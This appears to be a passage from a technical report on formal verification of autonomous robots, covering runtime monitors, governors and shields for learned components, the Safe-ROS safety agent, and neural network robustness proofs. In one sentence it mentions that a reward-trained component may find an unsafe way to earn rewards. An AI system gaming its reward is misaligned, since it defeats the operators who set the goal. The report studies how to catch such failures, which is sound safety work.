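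This safety net is useful because it does not depend on the earlier checks. If someone misread a contract when testing a node, a monitor can still detect the node breaking its guarantee. For instance, a monitor that compares the sensor's reading with its label could catch the reading of 300 labelled "green". Over 30 simulated runs, the monitors added negligible time to the mission. However, in these runs the rover met dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and turned back, so the timings don't cover the full route.

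The monitors can check only the messages that nodes publish, so the team had to modify the agent to publish some of its beliefs. VANDA generates monitors only for guarantees, so if a node produces a bad output because something outside the software broke the node's assumption, the monitor reports a violation but cannot identify the cause.

A monitor also cannot make up for a requirement missing from the contracts. In the earlier example, a fallen drum blocks the rover's way out of waypoint 7. The sensor has correctly labelled the radiation "red", and the agent has sent the command to go to the exit. Localisation outputs one position, and navigation correctly does not report an arrival. All four nodes satisfy the guarantees that the monitors check, so no alarm sounds while the rover sits in the radiation. A contract that required arrival at the exit within a set time would catch this, but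 RCL cannot yet express real-time limits.

### How widely the approach applies

Luckcuck and colleagues went back to 56 papers from their 2019 survey and judged whether the approach would suit the system in each. They judged it suitable for 20, only three of which involved verifying ROS nodes. Another 20 concerned swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which the composition rules cannot handle. Four concerned systems with no separate parts to attach contracts to. They considered ten borderline, mostly those about small teams of robots. They based these judgements on reading the papers, so the results show where the approach might fit but not how well it would work.

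They tried the rules on one system outside ROS, a rover that must recharge its battery. In an earlier study, researchers started from the requirement that the rover never runs out of power and showed that the contracts of its parts imply it. Working upwards from the parts with the new rules gave only the guarantee that the rover recharges fully when it needs to. This result is weaker because a rover that always recharges fully at the charger can still run flat on the way there. Deriving properties from the parts may reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to specify, but a safety case usually starts from a particular hazard, so it also needs a check that starts from the requirement and shows that the parts' contracts imply it.

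### Verifying the code itself

In most of this work, the proofs about software outside the agent apply to models of that software rather than its code. In 2020, Cardoso and colleagues gave as one reason that the rover's nodes were written in C++ or Python, and that they considered formal verification of such code "not currently feasible/possible". Monitors were partly a substitute for verifying the code.

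That judgement is now out of date for some compiled code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program finishes without crashing or misusing memory on any input below 64 MB.

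Claude worked on the compiled machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor, and not on the source code. As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) points out, developers therefore don't have to rewrite existing software in a language designed for verification. In principle, the method could be used on C++ nodes. C++ source code can also be verified directly. Category Labs, a blockchain developer, has done this since early 2025 for parts of its own software, including some that run concurrently.

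Python is harder to verify because it usually runs in an interpreter, so a proof about a Python node has to account for the interpreter too. The Anthropic project produced an interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows Python's standard behaviour. This is a step towards verifying Python programs, but it does not prove any particular program correct.

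None of these results concerns a robot. OpenNET notes that the proofs about libraries do not cover multithreading or dynamic linking (loading other code while a program runs). ROS nodes commonly use both. A nuclear robot also needs more than software that does not crash, since a navigation node could run for a year without a memory error and still stop 43 cm from its goal.

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing the specification, the model and its assumptions. The Jackal's contracts support this. An AI system that tried to prove the agent's contract as printed would fail, because no agent can satisfy it. If the AI system repaired the formula but kept the orange rule, it could validly prove that the rover abandons missions its operator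 wanted it to finish.

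## The five recipes and their reach to learned components

A person can specify the job of each of the Jackal's nodes in a few lines, but many useful robots will need an image classifier, which can't be specified that way. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020; revised 2021) is a position paper with no new experiment. It gives five "recipes" for applying formal methods to autonomous systems, one of which deals with learned components. Luckcuck drew the recipes from the group's 2019 survey and from experience on the RAIN programme, and presented them as the start of a larger cookbook.

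| Recipe | Target | Method | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify executive decisions | The robot's high-level choices | Model checking | Explicit rules make the choices, as in a BDI agent |
| Control machine learning | The output of a learned component | A governor | The governor can block the output before it affects the rest of the robot |
| Verify and enforce safety claims | The claims in the robot's safety documents | Runtime monitors | The monitor can observe the robot and, to enforce a claim, intercept its commands |
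| Verify tasks and missions | The design and order of the robot's tasks | Formal conditions that hold before and after each task | Someone has defined each task, including how it can fail |
| Set logical barriers | Places the robot must not enter | Monitors, model checking or both | The monitor can override the robot, or explicit rules choose its movements |

The group had already verified executive decisions on the Jackal. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* cites this recipe as a reason for having a BDI agent make a robot's main decisions.

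To illustrate safety claims, Luckcuck described turning a safety design document's account of a safety subsystem into a formal specification, checking it against the document's safety requirements, and then using it as a monitor. The check can reveal a design flaw before anyone builds the subsystem. One suitable claim would be that a laser cutter fires only when it points at the safe cutting zone, which Sellafield's fuse curtain enforces physically.

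Missions can fail because their tasks do not fit together. For example, "pick up a sample" might require an empty gripper, while the previous task, "move the drum", does not guarantee that the gripper ends up empty. Comparing the two conditions exposes the mistake before anyone programs the robot. Luckcuck also recommends specifying how the robot should recover when a task fails. The Jackal agent's move to the exit had no specified recovery.

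A logical barrier is a software limit on where the robot can go. It may lie just inside a wall or fence, so that the robot has room to brake. Model checking can show that the robot never chooses to cross the barrier, and a monitor can detect if the robot crosses it by accident.

### How a governor works

The recipe for machine learning starts from the ways learned components fail. A component can fit its training data too closely and do badly on real data, or it can meet a rare case that the training data did not include. If it learned by trial and error from rewards, it may have found an unsafe way to earn them.

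Luckcuck proposes putting a governor between the learned component and the rest of the robot, as does the white paper with ONR. The name comes from the mechanical governors that limit an engine's speed. The governor checks each output, or a series of outputs, against a specification of what is acceptable and blocks anything that doesn't meet it. An ordinary software monitor could do this, but engineers would then have to verify the monitor. Luckcuck therefore prefers one based on a formal specification, which engineers can check separately, although the specification can still set the wrong limits.

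Luckcuck pointed to three existing tools. WiseML enforces fixed rules on a system that explores an unknown environment by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). ROSMonitoring, which ran the Jackal's monitors, can also drop messages that break a specification. A *shield* replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

Dropping a message can be unsafe. If a planner keeps the last label it received, "clear floor", and the governor drops the next label because the classifier's confidence is too low, the planner continues as if the floor were clear. The governor needs a safe message to send instead, such as "unknown" or "stop".

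Engineers use an algorithm to generate a shield from a safety property and a model of the robot's surroundings. The algorithm finds the largest set of safe states, W, in which the robot always has at least one action that keeps it in W, whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits an action only if all its possible results are in W. For example, a rover that is one metre from a wall but needs two metres to brake is outside W, even though it has not hit anything yet, so the shield must slow it earlier.

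A shield's guarantee depends on its model of the surroundings. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) say in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that producing a correct and useful model is one of the current difficulties with shields. A shield for a waste store could fail if its model assumed dry concrete and the real floor was wet.

### When the classifier is confidently wrong

Luckcuck's main example is a driverless car whose classifier can recognise pedestrians and bicycles but has not learned to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, so it switches between the two labels. The governor enforces a rule that if the classifier has not settled on a label within a set time, the car slows down and prepares to stop.

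Suppose the classifier produces ten labels a second, and the governor requires three identical labels in a row within one second. If the labels alternate between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" for a full second, the car slows. The rule works without determining which label is right.

Now suppose the classifier labels the same scene "empty road" ten times in a row, with 99% confidence each time. The labels are stable, so the governor does nothing and the car drives on. A minimum confidence level, which Luckcuck also suggests, would not help either, because the two rules detect only unstable or low-confidence labels.

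A different governor could catch the error by using radar to measure the distance to the nearest object and requiring the car to brake whenever that distance is too short for its speed, whatever the classifier's label. The pond robot's separate ultrasonic or laser sensor served the same purpose.

A governor can protect against a confident error only if engineers can express the hazard precisely, for instance as a distance, speed or radiation dose, and the robot can sense it without relying on the learned component. Collisions usually meet both conditions, but waste sorting may not. If a classifier labels a damaged battery "scrap metal", a radiation detector will not reveal the mistake, and a governor with no other way to recognise batteries cannot check the label.

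Even when both conditions hold, the governor ensures only that the robot avoids the hazard. A robot with a poor classifier might stop every few metres and never finish its inspection.

### Safe-ROS: a safety agent on a real robot

In *Safe-ROS*, group members Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) tested a governor-like architecture on a physical robot, the four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, in a trial version of a nuclear inspection. A fellowship at RAICo, the hub's successor, supported the project.

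Safe-ROS has a control system, which drives the robot and may contain unverified components, and a safety system, which can override it. Benjumea and colleagues implemented one safety requirement: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. The two systems work together as follows:

1. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distances to surrounding objects, and a program converts its readings into a two-dimensional scan.
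2. The navigation software uses the scan and a stored map to estimate the robot's position, plan a path and send velocity commands.
3. A Java program reads the same scan. If the shortest distance is below 5 cm, it gives the safety agent the belief `too_close`.
4. The safety agent, written in Gwendolen, has a single plan. When it acquires the belief `too_close`, it sends a stop signal and then records the belief `stopped`.
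5. An "orchestrator" node between the navigation software and the wheels normally passes on velocity commands unchanged. After a stop signal, it replaces them with zero.

Safe-ROS is only indirect evidence about controlling machine learning, because its navigation software was conventional and contained no neural network. However, the safety agent never examines how that software chooses its commands, so a developer could replace the software with a neural network that sends the same kind of commands, and the proofs about the agent and the orchestrator would not change.

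### What the Safe-ROS proofs cover

Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to prove this property of the safety agent:

□ (B too_close → ◇ B stopped)

Whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. The agent records `stopped` after sending the signal, without checking the wheels, so this property has the same weakness as the Jackal's `going(0)`.

The check itself may also be flawed. AJPF explores only the perceptions that the verification environment generates, and the published excerpt of that environment generates only `stopped`. If the full code never generates `too_close` either, the agent never acquires that belief and the plan triggered by it never runs. The property would then hold *vacuously*, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. AJPF would report success even for an agent that accelerated towards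 obstacles.

A developer can test for this by asking AJPF to prove that the agent *never* believes it is too close. If that proof also succeeds, the original result doesn't show how the agent reacts. The plan here is short enough for a reader to confirm that it sends the stop signal, but with a larger agent, a vacuous proof could hide a real fault.

Benjumea and colleagues modelled the orchestrator in Dafny because the real node is written in Python. Dafny proved that the modelled node outputs zero velocity while a stop request is active and otherwise passes each command on unchanged. This is the more useful proof for a learned controller because it covers every velocity command the controller could send.

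The model leaves two gaps. First, it outputs a zero velocity only when a new velocity command arrives. If the navigation software crashed while the robot was moving, no new command would come, so the proof would not guarantee a stop. Second, Benjumea and colleagues say the robot resumes normal driving when the stop signals cease, but in the model a stop request stays active until a message cancels it. The proof therefore does not cover how the robot starts moving again.

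### Tests and remaining hazards

Benjumea and colleagues tested Safe-ROS on a mission that visited three inspection points and returned to the start. In a simulated waste store, the agent stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the navigation software to keep its paths away from obstacles. The agent still intervened several times after the change. These interventions support the case for a separate safety system, but they also show that such protection can make it harder for a robot to do its job.

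In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. They reported that it stopped in every case, but did not give the number of trials or the stopping distances. The simulation and the laboratory had different layouts, so their results are hard to compare directly. A University of Manchester project proposal, *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026), suggests building a simulation of the laboratory itself.

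The tests do not remove the need for a deadline. The requirement uses the word "immediately", but AJPF can only prove that something happens "eventually". A robot that travels at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 0.5 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, that is 12.5 cm, so the robot would hit an obstacle first detected at 5 cm. The published code also uses the shortest reading in the scan as the distance to the obstacle, and this may be measured from the scanner rather than the robot's edge.

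The two systems also share a scanner, a computer and the program that produces the two-dimensional scan. If the scan misses a low pipe, the navigation software may drive the robot towards it and the safety agent will not intervene. Safe-ROS therefore only partly meets the condition that the robot can sense the hazard independently. Taylor and Benjumea state in *Nuclear Inspection Case Study* that nuclear safety systems must be physically separate and independent. Benjumea and colleagues accept this requirement and envisage separate processors and duplicate sensors in a final version.

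Stopping may not make the robot safe, since it could come to rest in a high-radiation area or block an exit. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a hardware cut-off could enforce the present rule. They plan to give the safety system more complex behaviour, such as returning to a door using its own stored waypoints. A simple switch cannot do that, so verifying the agent's reasoning would then become worthwhile. But the agent would need the robot's position, and if it took that from the navigation software, it would depend on the system it is supposed to supervise.

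### Verifying the neural network itself

Engineers can also try to prove properties of the learned component directly. According to Luckcuck, a key question for a deep neural network is whether it could give different labels to two inputs that look identical to a person.

Verification tools commonly check a property called *local robustness*. Suppose the network gives an image x₀ the label *c*, and let f_c(x) be its score for that label on an image *x*. The network is robust around x₀ if:

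f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label *j* and every image *x* within ε of x₀

"Within ε" usually means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than the small number ε.

One way to prove this is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. For example, a toy network might take two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, calculate *h* = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and output "drum" if *h* is above 0.05 and "floor" otherwise. If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, *h* stays between 0.1 and 0.3, so the label is always "drum". If each can change by up to 0.1, *h* can fall to 0 and the label can become "floor". In a large network, the calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so a tool may have to split the problem into many cases to reach an answer.

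Farrell and colleagues describe several other techniques and a competition, VNN-COMP, that compares the tools. The tools now handle more than simple classifiers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites robustness checks for networks that label each part of an image, and a 2026 tool, NNV3, for new types of network.

A robustness proof shows that a network will give slightly altered copies of an image the same label, even if that label is wrong, such as "floor" for a photograph of a drum. The proof covers only images close to the ones that engineers chose, and a drum lying on its side in poor light may be far from all of them. When engineers combine contracts, a robustness proof therefore does not satisfy an assumption in a planner's contract that labels are correct.

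Engineers can prove more when a network's inputs have a physical meaning. If a network sets a rover's speed from its distance to a wall, they can combine the network with a model of the rover's motion and check that the rover never hits the wall. Farrell and colleagues point to a separate set of tools for such controllers. They also describe an underwater vehicle for inspecting pipes, for which engineers verified both aspects of the complete control loop and networks that interpret sonar images. They still consider it an open problem to turn results about individual networks into guarantees for a whole system.

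### Combining learning with symbolic reasoning

Other researchers have begun to verify perception and reasoning together. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a neural network extracts symbols from raw data and a logical component reasons about their probabilities. The arrangement resembles a classifier that supplies an agent with beliefs. They proved that exact verification is computationally intractable in general and developed an approximate method that scaled exponentially better than existing solvers. They used it to verify a safety property on real driving data.

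The RAIN group has done less on this combination. Dennis's *Publications* lists a 2018 paper on autonomous nuclear waste management, which Luckcuck cites as an example of combining symbolic and learned AI. It also lists a 2023 position paper by Dennis, Farrell and Fisher on different degrees of integration between the two.

Dennis's recent work with language models concerns text, not robots. In a 2025 paper, Quan, Valentino, Dennis and Freitas used a language model to translate written explanations into logic so that a theorem prover could check whether the conclusions followed. According to the abstract in Dennis's *BibTeX References*, their changes improved the translations by 18% to 40% over the previous best system on three datasets. The theorem prover acts somewhat like a governor because it can reject a faulty argument from a learned component. But it does not check whether the premises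 are true, so an argument with a false premise can pass here too.

For robots, Farrell and colleagues recommend a "safety shell", in which a BDI agent supervises a learned controller and intercepts unsafe actions, much as in Safe-ROS. They estimate that fully certified systems combining learning and symbolic reasoning are more than 20 years away. That forecast came out of a workshop in June 2024, before AI could prove properties of software on the scale of Anthropic's recent project. Faster proofs may bring the date forward, but they do not make it easier to specify what a classifier should do.
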